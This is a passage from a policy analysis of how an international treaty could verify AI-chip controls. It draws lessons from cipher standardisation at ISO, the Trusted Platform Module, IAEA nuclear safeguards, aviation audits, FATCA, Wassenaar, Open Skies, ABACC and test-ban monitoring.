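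Delegates therefore asked for the designers' reasoning. Both ciphers scramble data in repeated rounds, and extra rounds make a cipher safer but slower, so delegates wanted to know how the NSA had decided how many were enough. In spring 2017 the Americans circulated a 22-page explanation and dropped the weakest versions of the ciphers, but critics found that the explanation relied heavily on outside research. According to delegates who opposed the ciphers, the NSA's representatives also refused to say whether the agency knew of unpublished attacks.

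A draft needed support from about two-thirds of the countries voting for or against it.

| Ballot | For | Against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 15 | 8 | 65% |
| Summer 2017 | 15 | 7 | 68% |
| Early 2018 | 14 | 8 | 64% |

In the first ballot another 26 countries abstained, many of them probably because they lacked the expertise to judge. In April 2018 the committee met in Wuhan, China, and voted eight countries to four, with four abstentions, to cancel the project. It said the decision was a judgement on the level of confidence in the ciphers, not on their security.

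Despite the refusal, another ISO committee published standards in November 2018 for using both ciphers in radio identification tags, according to NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update*. ISO/IEC confirmed the Simon standard in 2024. The tags need very light encryption, which gave that committee a practical reason to accept the ciphers. The sponsor of a distrusted standard can therefore sometimes get it approved by a different committee.

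Simon and Speck might have had an easier reception before the Dual EC revelations, so the votes reflect the NSA's record as well as its conduct in the meetings. Despite that record, cryptographers from many countries entered the competition that the US standards agency NIST opened in 2016 for encryption that could withstand quantum computers.

### The Trusted Platform Module

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small security chip inside a computer. It protects secret keys, records what software the computer loads at startup and can send that record to another party. These functions make it more similar than a cipher to the mechanisms in a chip security rule. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium founded by American companies, writes the TPM specification.

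China responded with a rival chip, the Trusted Cryptographic Module (TCM), and issued specifications for it in December 2007, according to a leaked cable from U.S. Embassy Beijing (2008). Embassy diplomats saw the chip as part of a wider effort to promote Chinese standards and reduce reliance on foreign technology.

The TPM became an international standard in 2009. This required approval from at least 75% of the national bodies that voted (ISO/IEC, 2009), but it is unclear how China voted. That December, the Trusted Computing Group (2009) announced a regional forum in Beijing and invited organizations in greater China to take part.

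By then the consortium was working on a new version, TPM 2.0. *Trusted Platform Module Evolution* (Osborn and Challener, 2013) lists flexibility among the aims of the revision. The older chip depended on particular algorithms, while the new specification lets manufacturers choose from a list. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Algorithm Registry* (2023) includes two Chinese algorithms, SM2 for signatures and SM3 for hashes.

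China voted for TPM 2.0 in 2015. The Trusted Computing Group (2015) named 23 countries that approved it, also including Russia, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates. India and Brazil are not on the list, though they may have abstained or not voted.

Five months after its vote, China still barred foreign encryption products, including TPM chips, and allowed only certified domestic ones, according to *Introduction on the Commercial Cryptography Scheme in China* (2015), a presentation given in Washington. The presentation described no such limit on standard algorithms. A Chinese encryption official had likewise told the Americans in 2008 that products could use foreign public algorithms if they passed testing. China was thus more willing to accept foreign algorithms than foreign devices. The new specification suited that policy because a Chinese company could build a compliant chip around Chinese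 algorithms.

Computer makers have adapted their products to the Chinese market. Lenovo's server manual page *Enable TPM/TCM* says that the built-in TPM is not supported for customers in mainland China, who can add a card with either a TCM or a TPM. In July 2025 China announced a revision of its own trusted-computing standard for servers, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Standardisation Administration issued plan for the revision of recommended national standard*.

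In October 2014 Germany's standards institute, DIN, asked ISO to withdraw the draft TPM 2.0 standard for security chips (DIN 2014). It complained that the chip would arrive switched on, that owners could never turn it off completely, and that some of its controls would be beyond their reach. It warned that German government computers might end up "under alien control". DIN had accepted the 2009 standard as consistent with German requirements, so it was objecting to changes in the design rather than to the chip's American origin.

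DIN also disliked the flexibility that suited China. So many different chips could comply with the new specification that compliance no longer guaranteed the protections Germany wanted. Treaty drafters would face the same problem. If they let each country choose its own components, more governments might sign, but inspectors would find it harder to know what a compliant device did.

Americans, like Germans, have cared about who takes part in developing another country's standards. In 2008 American companies objected that international firms had no opportunity to help develop the standards Beijing wanted to impose on security products. China had earlier tried to make its own wireless encryption system mandatory, but dropped the plan after Washington complained. ISO later refused to adopt the system (Redmond Channel Partner, *China's Wireless Encryption Standard Rejected*, 2006).

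### From ciphers to AI chips

The standards that other countries accepted most readily had published designs, but so did Dual EC, Simon and Speck, which were accepted less readily. AES also came with public reasons for each decision, and nobody outside the American government had to use it. China could accept TPM 2.0 while replacing both the algorithms and the chip. The Commerce Department could imitate some of this, for example by publishing its reasons for the design of a location check and paying outsiders to attack it.

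An AI chip is harder to examine than a cipher such as AES, the American encryption standard. Indian programmers can write their own version of AES from the published standard and confirm that it gives the same results as other versions, without American products or help, but they cannot make their own copy of an Nvidia chip. The chip matters for encryption too, because even a faultless cipher offers little protection if the chip that runs it leaks the key.

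Certification does not close this gap. Bernstein and colleagues found that one certified version of the OpenSSL encryption library failed its self-test whenever someone set it to use Dual EC. If a testing programme could miss such an obvious fault in published software, a certificate would be weak evidence that a chip had no deliberately hidden fault.

These standards also differ from a location check in purpose. AES protects its users' secrets, and none of the standards was created to police its users. A location check gives someone else information about a chip's owner, who may want the check to fail. Germany's request for an off switch was reasonable for an office computer, but an off switch would defeat a treaty if any owner could use it without consequences. The parties could replace parts of a location check with their own, but they could not make the check optional for owners.

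The American government also planned to use AES for its own sensitive information, so a weakness that others could discover would have endangered American secrets. Applying a location check to chips in Texas, which Huizenga's text would exempt, would likewise give Americans more reason to look for flaws in it. This would not be enough to reassure a rival, because a hidden key like the one possible in Dual EC is useful only to whoever holds it. The NSA could have used that generator safely while reading other people's messages. Any secret numbers in a shared system would therefore have to come from a process that no single state controlled, such as the digital coin flip that Cankaya and colleagues propose for their network taps.

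## Imposed rules that later became shared regimes

People who want to build treaty verification on export controls expect the United States to start the system alone and share it later. It has done something similar before. In the 1960s it handed many of its inspections of foreign reactors to an international agency, and the Soviet Union came to support that agency's inspections after opposing them for years. Aviation audits, exchanges of bank data and controls on strategic trade also began with American pressure, and governments that had resisted that pressure or had no part in it later joined.

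How far these cases support the plan for chips depends on what Washington threatened, who took control afterwards, whether the United States accepted the same checks, which governments accepted the results, and how long the process took.

### From American to international nuclear inspectors

In the mid-1950s the United States began supplying research reactors and enriched uranium to other countries. In return, according to Bunn (2006), in *Brief History of NPT Safeguards Article*, buyers let American inspectors check that nobody had taken the uranium to make weapons. Bunn helped negotiate the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) for the United States. The checks resembled a chip security rule because the supplier monitored its own exports after the sale without being monitored itself.

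The IAEA, the international nuclear agency, opened in 1957 with the power to inspect but no system for doing so. Fischer writes in *History of the IAEA* that the idea of admitting foreign inspectors to their most advanced laboratories shocked many governments. So the rules the agency's board approved in 1961 let a government reject any inspector, choose the inspector's route and get at least a week's notice of most visits. India and the Soviet Union still opposed the system. Governments could also see that the inspections would not cover most of Western Europe, the Soviet Union's allies or the countries with nuclear weapons.

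American officials argued from 1961 to 1963 about whether to push their nuclear customers into accepting IAEA inspectors, and generally preferred to persuade them. Japan had proposed the change itself in 1958, but Fischer writes that every other partner objected strenuously at first, because they were on friendly terms with the American inspectors and an IAEA inspector might come from a hostile country. They gave in because many of their agreements were coming up for amendment and they still depended on American nuclear supplies.

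Washington therefore used its leverage to make partners accept an international inspectorate in place of an American one. Allies could likewise resist a shared chip regime. A Dutch cloud company used to answering the Commerce Department may not welcome a team that includes Chinese engineers, and Washington might have to press the Dutch government to admit them.

In September 1963 Japan agreed to place all its American-supplied plants, including two large reactors, and their fuel under IAEA inspection. Lawmakers at a congressional hearing in the mid-1960s heard that the United States and six other countries had amended their agreements the year before to allow such transfers of inspection to the IAEA. By the middle of 1970 the agency's board had approved inspection agreements with 32 countries covering 78 reactors, up from 11 countries and 36 reactors in 1964. The IAEA attributes the growth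 of its inspections in the mid-1960s to the American decision to allow these transfers.

The Soviet Union changed its mind about inspections just before these transfers. In June 1963 its delegate startled the board by supporting inspections of large reactors and saying that Moscow had always considered inspection the agency's most important task. Fischer cites better relations after the Cuban missile crisis and Moscow's regret at having helped China towards a bomb, but thinks the main reason was fear of West Germany's growing nuclear industry. In 1966 Poland and Czechoslovakia, both Soviet allies, offered to accept full IAEA inspections if West Germany did the same.

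Moscow changed its position because it wanted to see what a country it distrusted was doing, and an international agency was the most likely way to do that, not because it had watched the American system work well. China might also accept a system with American origins if it let Chinese officials see something they cared about, such as what American data centres were doing. Huizenga's text exempts chips inside the United States, so it would not give them that kind of access.

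### The quarrel over Euratom

Euratom, the nuclear organization of the six countries that founded the European Communities, was the major exception to the transfers. In 1958 the United States agreed to let Euratom check for itself how its members used American nuclear material. Sterling Cole, the American who headed the IAEA, protested to President Eisenhower by telegram. Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, sided with Cole. Both feared that other regions might set up their own organizations to escape international inspection. Eisenhower and the State Department went ahead anyway, partly because they wanted strong European institutions that would bind West Germany to its neighbours.

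The decision gave the Soviet Union no part in inspecting West Germany's nuclear industry, the one that worried it most. Fischer blames it for much of Moscow's early hostility to IAEA inspections, since inspections that left out West Germany were of little use to the Soviets. A chip regime in which American allies checked one another without outside inspectors could give China the same reason to stay out.

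The disagreement peaked during the NPT negotiations. The Soviets insisted on IAEA inspections throughout Euratom except in France, which had its own nuclear weapons. West Germany and Italy refused to admit inspectors who might be Soviet citizens. In 1965 the Americans tried to satisfy everyone with a draft that called for IAEA "or equivalent" inspections. The 1966 draft left inspections out.

An American official then suggested that Euratom's inspectors could act like a company's bookkeepers, and the IAEA's like outside auditors who check the books. A Soviet diplomat, Roland Timerbaev, proposed that countries could accept inspections "either individually or together with other states", which would allow Euratom's members to join as a group. Bunn and Timerbaev, who had got to know each other on walks in the mountains near Geneva, helped turn these ideas into a text that neither had permission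 to negotiate. Each side told its own government that the other had drafted it. A revised version went to the Geneva disarmament conference in January 1968.

The treaty left Euratom and the IAEA to work out the details. A committee of 48 countries spent eight months writing a standard inspection agreement. Japan wanted the IAEA to check only that a government was applying its own controls, but the United States and the Soviet Union together insisted that the agency make independent measurements. Euratom's members delayed ratifying the treaty until they were satisfied with the terms, and at first offered the IAEA only spot checks on Euratom's work.

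Euratom and the IAEA signed an agreement in April 1973 under which both inspect. Euratom's inspectors spend more days at each plant, but the IAEA reaches its own conclusions. Japan asked for the same treatment and got it, on condition that it built a national system as independent and technically effective as Euratom's. IAEA negotiators justified these special terms on technical grounds. Fischer calls this "a convenient fiction", because the real purpose was to get West Germany and Japan to ratify the treaty. The Euratom agreement took effect in February 1977, and arguments over particular plants lasted another two years.

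The settlement would fit the case of the Dutch inspectors, whom India has reason to doubt. They could keep counting chips near Amsterdam while an international team recounted some of the chips with its own equipment. India would then have less need to decide whether the Dutch were free of American influence.

### The American offer to open civil plants

West German and Japanese companies feared that inspections would burden them and spare their American competitors. On 2 December 1967 President Johnson tried to reassure them by offering to open American nuclear plants to the IAEA, except those with direct significance for national security. The United States had already invited the agency in 1962 to test its procedures on four American reactors. In August and September 1967 ten IAEA inspectors tracked ten tons of used fuel through a reprocessing plant in New York State and accounted for more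 than 99.7% of the nuclear material.

Johnson's offer became a formal agreement 13 years later, on 9 December 1980, according to *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, a fact sheet from DTRA, an American defence agency. The United States can take a plant off the list if the plant starts doing national security work, and the agreement does not limit how the United States uses its nuclear material. The inspections therefore spread some of the inconvenience to American companies but did not verify any American promise of restraint.

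An AI treaty between rivals would have to go further. In the NPT negotiations, the United States and the Soviet Union shared the goal of stopping other countries from building weapons that the two of them would keep. If a treaty limited large AI projects in the United States and China, each would need inspectors in the other's data centres, including some that did military work. An offer like Johnson's would let Washington withdraw those military sites from inspection.

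Belfield, whose Secure Chips Agreement borrows from this history, notes that AI supply is more concentrated than nuclear supply. Each dual-use item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. This concentration would help the allies start a regime sooner, but it might also make them less willing to share it, because they would need less cooperation from others.

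### Ratings for foreign aviation regulators

Aviation had international rules long before the United States pressed other countries to follow them. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, each government oversees its own airlines according to standards set by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency. For decades, ICAO had no programme for checking that governments did so. After several crashes of foreign airliners, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began assessing other countries' regulators under a programme it formally established in August 1992.

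An American team typically spends a week with the regulator and examines eight areas, such as its laws, its staff training and its ability to correct safety problems. A regulator that falls short in any one of them goes into Category 2. According to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*, airlines from a Category 2 country can keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add any, and airlines that do not yet fly there cannot start. The FAA has published its findings since 1994, so passengers can avoid those airlines too.

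To adapt an example from Detra's *The Legitimacy of the International Civil Aviation Organization's Universal Safety Oversight Audit* (2006), American officials could not order Togo to hire more inspectors, but they could keep Togolese aircraft out of the United States. By April 2006 they had published ratings for 99 regulators, 22 of them failing. Critics objected to the damage the ratings did to countries' reputations and their airlines' business. Most governments agreed that everyone should meet the standards, but they did not want a single country to enforce them.

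ICAO began its own assessments in March 1996, but only of governments that volunteered, and it kept the results secret. The first 45 visits showed an alarming gap between the compliance governments had reported and what assessors found. In November 1997 the heads of national aviation authorities called for compulsory audits, and ICAO's assembly agreed the next year. ICAO's *USOAP Background and Evolution* dates the launch of the compulsory audits to January 1999, less than seven years after the FAA programme began.

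These audits are only loosely "compulsory", since each country signs a memorandum before the auditors arrive and ICAO cannot punish a country that fails. It relies on publicity, and in 2006 only about 40% of its members had agreed to let it publish the details. Even so, ICAO (2025) reported that by January it had carried out audit work in 187 countries, or 97% of its members.

The United States accepts the same audits. It scored 91.13% in 2007, and in July 2024 ICAO sent 12 auditors from ten countries, as AVweb's *ICAO Launches Probe Of U.S. Aviation Safety Infrastructure* reported. They found no significant safety concerns, according to the aviation news service The Air Current. In the presentation *USOAP Audit of the United States*, American officials later complained that the auditors had not coordinated their work and that the country had nowhere to take disagreements during the visit.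 India had made a similar complaint about American officials in the shrimp case.

Detra thought the international audits might prove more effective because governments consent to them and the results appear neutral. In 2006 Detra suggested that the American programme was perhaps nearing the end of its usefulness, but the FAA kept it going. European governments added their own inspections from 1996, and in 2006 the European Union published its first list of banned airlines. Washington accepted outside audits but kept its own ratings and penalties. It could do the same with chips, letting a treaty organization run location checks while the Commerce Department kept a separate list of customers it refused to supply.

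Aviation had two advantages that chips lack. FAA inspectors measured foreign regulators against ICAO's standards, which other governments had helped to write, so those governments could object to American enforcement while still accepting the standards. Chip security has no comparable international standard, and the Commerce Department would be writing the first one. Governments also share an interest in safe flights. Countries that fail aviation audits often lack money or trained staff, whereas a chip treaty's inspectors would most need to catch a country that was deliberately hiding something.

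### Bank data and the 30% penalty

In 2010 Congress passed the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA) to find Americans who hid money abroad. The law required foreign banks to report their American customers' accounts to the US tax authority. A bank that refused would lose 30% of certain payments from American sources, such as interest on American bonds. Like the Foreign Direct Product Rule, FATCA reached foreign companies through something they could not easily do without, in this case American financial markets.

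Many banks could not comply without breaking privacy laws at home, so their governments negotiated with Washington. Under most of the resulting agreements, banks report to their own country's tax authority, which passes the data to Washington. International Tax Review's *How tax transparency went global* traces the later international standard to the first model agreement, published in mid-2012, which committed its signatories to developing a common system.

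Mason, a legal scholar, acknowledges that critics call FATCA unilateral and extraterritorial but argues that cooperation was the key to implementing it. Both descriptions fit, because governments bargained over the method, but if a country declined to bargain, its banks faced the penalty.

Once governments were collecting this data for Washington, they wanted it for themselves. International Tax Review's *Global FATCA coming soon to a country near you* reported that countries that had refused to exchange taxpayer information dropped some of their objections. France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Britain planned a trial exchange that would build on FATCA. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, then drew up the Common Reporting Standard, which the trade publication International Adviser describes as based on the American law.

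On 29 October 2014, 51 governments signed an agreement in Berlin to exchange data automatically. About fifty more joined later, including all the traditional tax havens, according to *How the United States Shapes Global Rules against Tax Evasion and Avoidance*. The first exchanges took place in 2017, seven years after Congress passed FATCA.

China signed the tax agreement in December 2015 and began exchanging data in 2018. India, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates also take part. How these four governments would treat a chip security rule is uncertain, but all of them accepted a tax system that grew out of an American threat. This is better evidence than the nuclear case that outsiders may accept a system that began with coercion.

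But the governments had good reasons of their own to join. Each one learns about its residents' foreign accounts, which helps it collect tax. It gathers reports from banks on its own territory, under its own law, and chooses which partners to send them to. It does not have to trust American data, because the United States never joined.

*Should the United States Adopt CRS?*, an essay in the Michigan Law Review, discusses a report by Congress's auditors that did not recommend joining CRS. The United States already gets the information it wants through FATCA and sends back less than it receives. For example, it generally does not tell other governments the balances of their residents' American accounts. A wealthy Brazilian who moves money from Zurich to Miami can therefore escape much of the reporting.

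Other countries could build a tax regime without the United States because each exchange of account information is useful by itself. If Brazil learns about a Brazilian's account in Zurich, it can tax the income even if it learns nothing about accounts in Miami. But an AI treaty that didn't cover chips in the United States would do little for China. FATCA therefore gives reason to hope that third states will accept a rule that began as coercion, but also reason to doubt that the United States will later accept the same rule for itself.

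### From COCOM to the Wassenaar Arrangement

Washington has pressed its allies over export controls since the start of the Cold War. From 1950, the United States and its allies met in COCOM, an informal committee in Paris, to agree on what to keep from the Soviet bloc and, soon afterwards, China. A 1951 American law known as the Battle Act threatened to end aid to any country that knowingly allowed forbidden shipments, but it permitted exceptions when the goods were not arms. Presidents repeatedly made these exceptions because cutting off an ally's aid would have weakened the alliance the controls were meant to protect. In 1957, Britain openly abandoned the stricter rules for China, and other members followed.

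COCOM gave allies some power over Washington too. Any member, including the United States, needed the consent of all the others to sell a listed item as an exception. After Poland declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan barred American companies from supplying equipment for a pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. In June 1982 he bypassed the committee and extended the ban to American companies' foreign subsidiaries and to European companies that used American technology under licence.

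European governments resisted the American ban. France ordered the French subsidiary of Dresser, an American company, to deliver its compressors, and Britain forbade several companies to obey the ban. In September a court in The Hague ordered the Dutch subsidiary of a Texan company to honour its contract, finding that international law did not support the American claim of jurisdiction. Reagan lifted the ban in November, after less than five months. A European government could resist in the same way today, but a court order would not get a data centre the Nvidia chips it needed for the next year.

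COCOM closed in March 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Its members then founded the Wassenaar Arrangement with several of the countries they had once restricted, including Russia. The United States held up Russia's entry until Russia promised, in 1995, to sign no new arms contracts with Iran. The arrangement began work in 1996, and China has never joined it.

Russia, a country that COCOM existed to contain, thus came to help write the control list. But the new members accepted much weaker rules than COCOM's. Each government decides for itself what to license, and no other member can veto a sale. Members tell one another about some of their exports and refusals, but nobody inspects anything, so Wassenaar produces no findings that Russia would have to trust. The Cold War had also ended before Russia joined. Now relations are hostile again, and Russia can block additions to the list because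 they require unanimity. It has reportedly done so often since invading Ukraine in 2022.

### The four cases compared

The last column counts from the first American inspections, ratings, penalties or controls in each field.

| Case | What Washington could withhold | Who controls the shared regime | Did the United States accept the same checks? | Who accepted the results | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
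| Nuclear inspections | Reactors and fuel | The IAEA, working beside Euratom in Western Europe | Partly, at civil plants on a list it can change | The Soviet Union, Japan and Euratom's members, among others | About 8 years to the first large transfer and 22 to the Euratom settlement |
| Aviation audits | New flights to the United States | ICAO | Yes, but it kept its own ratings | Nearly every country | Under 7 years |
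| Bank data | 30% of certain payments | Each participating government, under an OECD standard | No | China, India, Brazil and the Emirates, among about 100 governments | 4 years to the standard and 7 to the first exchanges |
| Strategic trade | Aid, and later American technology | Each member of Wassenaar | It joined, but there are no checks | Russia joined and China did not, but there are no findings to accept | About 46 years |

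The table cannot give the odds that a chip security rule would follow the same path, because regimes that last leave agencies, archives and official histories, which make them easier to find than attempts that failed. An estimate would also have to count the failures. For example, a 2007 American law required foreign ports to scan every container bound for the United States by 2012. Very few ports ever did, and Washington has repeatedly postponed the requirement. The Helms-Burton Act of 1996 exposed foreign companies to American lawsuits if they used property that Cuba had confiscated from Americans. The European Union forbade its companies to comply, and no shared regime followed.

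None of the four regimes required a rival to rely on American-made devices, either. IAEA inspectors could measure uranium with instruments they had chosen and tested. ICAO's auditors read documents and questioned officials, and Chinese tax officials receive reports that foreign banks compile.

Washington could hand a chip location check over to a treaty organization, including the registry and the landmark servers, much as it handed its reactor inspections to the IAEA. But China would still have to wonder who had copied the device keys. Regimes that rivals negotiated from the start are more relevant to that problem, because both sides could argue about the equipment before anyone installed it.

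## Inspection regimes negotiated between rivals, and one that lost its neutrality

Rivals have sometimes agreed on inspection rules before anyone installed the equipment. This let them settle many of the doubts about hardware and data that a chip location check raises, but it did not stop governments from later leaving the agreements. In Iraq, the UN Security Council imposed inspections on a defeated country. China and the Soviet Union voted for them, but American intelligence agencies reportedly used the inspectors' equipment to spy.

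### How an Open Skies flight works

In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other photograph their territory from the air, but Moscow refused. President George H. W. Bush revived the idea in May 1989 and extended it to both sides' allies. Twenty-six states signed the *Treaty on Open Skies* (1992), and membership later grew to 34. Each member may fly an unarmed aircraft with cameras over another's entire territory, including its military bases. Any two members may make the same number of flights over each other.

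1. The visiting country gives notice to the host and all other members at least 72 hours before its team arrives.
2. The host either lets the visitors use their own aircraft or supplies one itself.
3. The side that did not supply the aircraft inspects it before take-off.
4. The visitors submit a flight plan, usually a day ahead, which may include any point in the country.
5. Officials from both countries fly together, and nobody may transmit pictures from the air.
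6. After landing, officials seal the film or data in front of both sides, who monitor the processing and each receive a set of images. Any other member can order copies.

These steps address both sides' suspicions. A host that worries the visitors' aircraft carries a hidden sensor can supply its own aircraft instead. The visitors may then worry that the host has rigged the cameras, so they can inspect them and photograph a test target on the ground to check image sharpness.

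The members dealt with other doubts about equipment in advance. They allowed only sensors that every member could buy, so nobody could bring secret technology, and any member could help certify an aircraft and its cameras. They also limited optical images to a resolution of 30 centimetres. That is enough to detect a tank but not its antenna, according to *Cooperative transparency* (Spitzer, 2019), a study by a German physicist who had observed the treaty's technical working group. The study found that the images were unusually well authenticated because Open Skies members process them in front of each other, while a satellite company processes its pictures alone.

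Open Skies gives the host country the right to supply the aircraft. A location check has no exact equivalent, because China could supply the landmark servers but not the chip's device key. The network taps that Cankaya proposes for AI data centres are closer to Open Skies, because both sides could buy and examine the same optical splitters.

### Ten years to start and two departures

The treaty did not take effect until January 2002. The Russian military feared espionage, and a deadlock between President Yeltsin and parliament held up ratification until 2001. The members used the delay to make more than 400 trial flights and practise certifying one another's aircraft.

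Joint certification also slowed later improvements. Experts began serious work on digital cameras in 2006, but Russia did not present the first system for certification until 2013. The United States then took eight months to sign the certificate because some American agencies suspected that the camera could gather too much information. A similar delay would matter more for AI chips, since Nvidia now releases new designs about once a year.

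Members also quarrelled over where aircraft could fly. From 2010 Russia refused flights close to its border with two breakaway regions of Georgia, and in 2014 it limited flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed territory between Poland and Lithuania, to 500 kilometres. The United States retaliated by restricting Russian flights over Hawaii. Georgia stopped accepting Russian flights in 2012, and a related dispute grounded every member's aircraft in 2018. None of these disputes was about whether the pictures were genuine.

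The United States left the Open Skies Treaty on 22 November 2020, although many allies and President-elect Joe Biden wanted it to stay (Reif and Bugos, *U.S. Completes Open Skies Treaty Withdrawal*, 2020). The Trump administration cited Russian violations (Congressional Research Service, *The Open Skies Treaty*, 2021).

Russia then asked the remaining members for written guarantees that it could keep flying over American bases in Europe and that they would not pass images of Russia to Washington. Graef's *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies* reports that Moscow gave them ten days, until 1 January 2021, to accept in a legally binding form. Sixteen European members rejected the deadline but offered to keep talking. President Putin had already said that flights by NATO members would "make everything available to our US partners". In May the Biden administration told Moscow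 that the United States would not rejoin, and Russia left that December.

The Russian *Foreign Ministry statement on the withdrawal of the Russian Federation* (2021) blamed Washington entirely. Moscow may have wanted to leave anyway, and the short deadline makes that more plausible. But its complaint about images would apply equally to chips. The treaty already allowed members to use the images only for the treaty's purposes, and Russia did not trust American allies to comply. If the United States left an AI treaty, China could likewise suspect Dutch inspectors of sending its records to Washington, even if Chinese engineers had helped design every device, because joint design would not make the allies independent.

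The departures also hurt smaller European states without satellites. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, observed that Open Skies had given them their own source of information. Some rented aircraft or shared flights to keep the cost down. Thirty-two members remain, according to the OSCE's *Open Skies Consultative Commission*, but the Russian ministry estimated that the two departures would shrink the area open to flights by about 80%. India or Brazil could face a similar loss if it relied on a chip treaty and the countries with most of the chips withdrew.

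### How Argentina and Brazil came to inspect each other

In the 1970s and 1980s, Argentina and Brazil each ran nuclear programmes that international inspectors did not fully cover. Neither had joined the NPT, which they considered discriminatory because it lets five countries keep nuclear weapons.

Outsiders suggested ways to check Argentina's and Brazil's nuclear programmes. In 1974 West German diplomats, whose country was preparing to sell Brazil reactors, proposed a South American inspectorate modelled on Euratom. In 1977 the American congressman Paul Findley proposed that the two countries inspect each other. *“A verification cotton” between crystals* (2025), a history based on government archives and interviews, describes how Argentina welcomed Findley's idea while Brazil dismissed it as one man's initiative.

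Relations had to improve before the two governments adopted something similar. They settled a dispute over river dams in 1979, and Brazil quietly helped Argentina during its 1982 war with Britain. Both countries then returned to civilian rule. In 1987 and 1988 their presidents visited an enrichment plant in each country, both of which had grown out of secret programmes.

Brazilian and Argentine officials first planned for each country's nuclear commission to inspect the other's plants, but then realized that an unexplained result could turn into a direct dispute between the governments. In July 1991 the two presidents agreed to create an independent body instead, the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). A Brazilian safeguards expert compared the agency to cotton placed between two crystals to stop them damaging each other. Inspectors from each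 country check the other's plants on the agency's behalf.

American and Western European observers had initially feared that the two countries might build a bomb together, and inspections run only by the two countries themselves could not rule that out. So in December 1991 both governments and ABACC signed an agreement with the IAEA. The IAEA takes its own measurements and reaches its own conclusions, much as it does under the Euratom settlement. Its inspectors doubted at first that ABACC could do the technical work. Marco Marzo, who later led ABACC, recalled that it took three years to convince them.

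ABACC carried out more than 3,200 inspections in its first three decades, including 114 during the pandemic year of 2020, according to *30 years of ABACC* (Marzo, Maceiras and colleagues, 2021). ABACC and the IAEA have agreed on about 40 sets of procedures for using the same equipment. Marzo and colleagues worked for ABACC, and a large number of inspections does not prove that inspectors would catch a cheat. But the IAEA has its own measurements to judge by, and its director general, Rafael Grossi, credited ABACC with helping to end a possible nuclear arms race.

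Countries that sell nuclear technology took longer to decide how far they would rely on the four-party agreement. *The NSG Decision on Sensitive Nuclear Transfers*, by Jonas, Carlson and Goorevich, describes a June 2011 meeting of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's 46 members. The suppliers wanted buyers of the most sensitive equipment to accept an additional protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors wider access, including to undeclared sites. They also accepted the four-party agreement as an alternative, after more than six years of talks, according to the Brazilian government. The Arms Control Association's *NSG Revises Rules on Sensitive Exports* reported that critics called this a major flaw because ABACC's arrangements offered less assurance.

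Outside governments came to rely on checks that Argentina and Brazil had designed for themselves. But the two countries are an imperfect model for the United States and China, because they had largely stopped being rivals before they let each other's inspectors in.

### The network that listens for nuclear tests

Experts began designing the test-ban monitoring network before relations between the rivals improved. In 1976, after a Swedish proposal, governments at the Geneva disarmament talks set up a group of scientists from Western, Soviet-bloc and neutral countries. For two decades the group worked out how countries could exchange seismic data to detect underground explosions. It ran large international trials in 1984 and 1991 and started another in 1995. When diplomats negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty between 1994 and 1996, they already had a tested design for much of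 the network.

The treaty provides for 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories. Some stations measure ground movement, while others pick up sound underwater, pick up very low-frequency sound in the air or collect radioactive traces. About nine in ten are finished. Host countries run the stations, which sign their data so that anyone can detect later changes. Simmons and his colleagues had wanted this protection for American sensors in the Soviet Union. A data centre in Vienna offers both the raw data and its own analysis to every country that has signed the treaty, but governments decide whether an event was a nuclear test.

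Parts of this system were originally American. In the 1950s the US Air Force set up a station at Alice Springs, in central Australia, to detect Soviet nuclear explosions, and the station is now part of the treaty's network. The experts' last trial used a prototype data centre in Arlington, Virginia, and engineers later transferred its software to Vienna. This is good evidence that a treaty can take over equipment that one country built to watch its rival, even on an ally's territory. However, Australia was a willing partner, and other governments had a say in the network's rules before they relied on it.

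The Alice Springs station was also easier for them to accept because other stations can detect the same explosions. Waves from a large explosion travel around the world, and more than 100 stations in the network detected North Korea's test of September 2017. If the Americans falsified the readings at Alice Springs, those readings would not match the ones from other countries. Comparing results from landmark servers would not expose a copied device key, because every server would accept it.

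China also worried during the negotiations that the United States, which had far better satellites and intelligence services, might use their findings to demand inspections inside China. Under the compromise, a government may cite its own intelligence when it asks for an inspection, but at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council must approve the request. A chip treaty could similarly treat American export records as a reason to ask for an inspection, but not as proof of a violation.

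China signed the treaty in 1996, but the treaty organization did not certify a station on Chinese territory until December 2016. The treaty has still not taken effect, because 44 named countries must ratify it first. The United States and China have signed but not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Until the treaty takes effect, the stations keep sending data, but nobody can order an on-site inspection.

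India never signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Its main objections were that the treaty did not commit the nuclear powers to disarm by any date and could not take effect unless India ratified it. Better monitoring would not have met either objection. India might refuse an AI treaty that let the United States and China keep the largest AI projects while limiting everyone else's, however fair its inspections were.

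### Checking a warhead without seeing inside

Seismic stations can be thousands of kilometres from a country's secrets, but an inspector checking a nuclear warhead has to measure the secret object itself. Harack and colleagues call the problem a transparency–security trade-off, because a country may have to reveal something useful to a rival to prove that it is complying. An information barrier is a device that measures the object but shows the inspector only a yes or a no.

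In September 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA began designing a system to check plutonium from dismantled weapons without revealing the measurements. A detector would measure the radiation coming from a closed container, and a computer would compare the measurements with agreed limits and turn on a green or red light.

One check used the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239, which is low in plutonium made for weapons. Suppose the agreed limit is 0.1 and a container holds 6 parts of plutonium-240 to 94 parts of plutonium-239. The ratio is 6 ÷ 94, or about 0.064, so the light turns green. The inspector learns that the ratio is below 0.1 but not its exact value.

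The limit must not change between measurements, because an inspector who could adjust it could halve the range of possible values with each answer. After ten answers, the range would be about a thousandth of its original size. A device that reported whether an AI training run had stayed under a cap would need the same protection.

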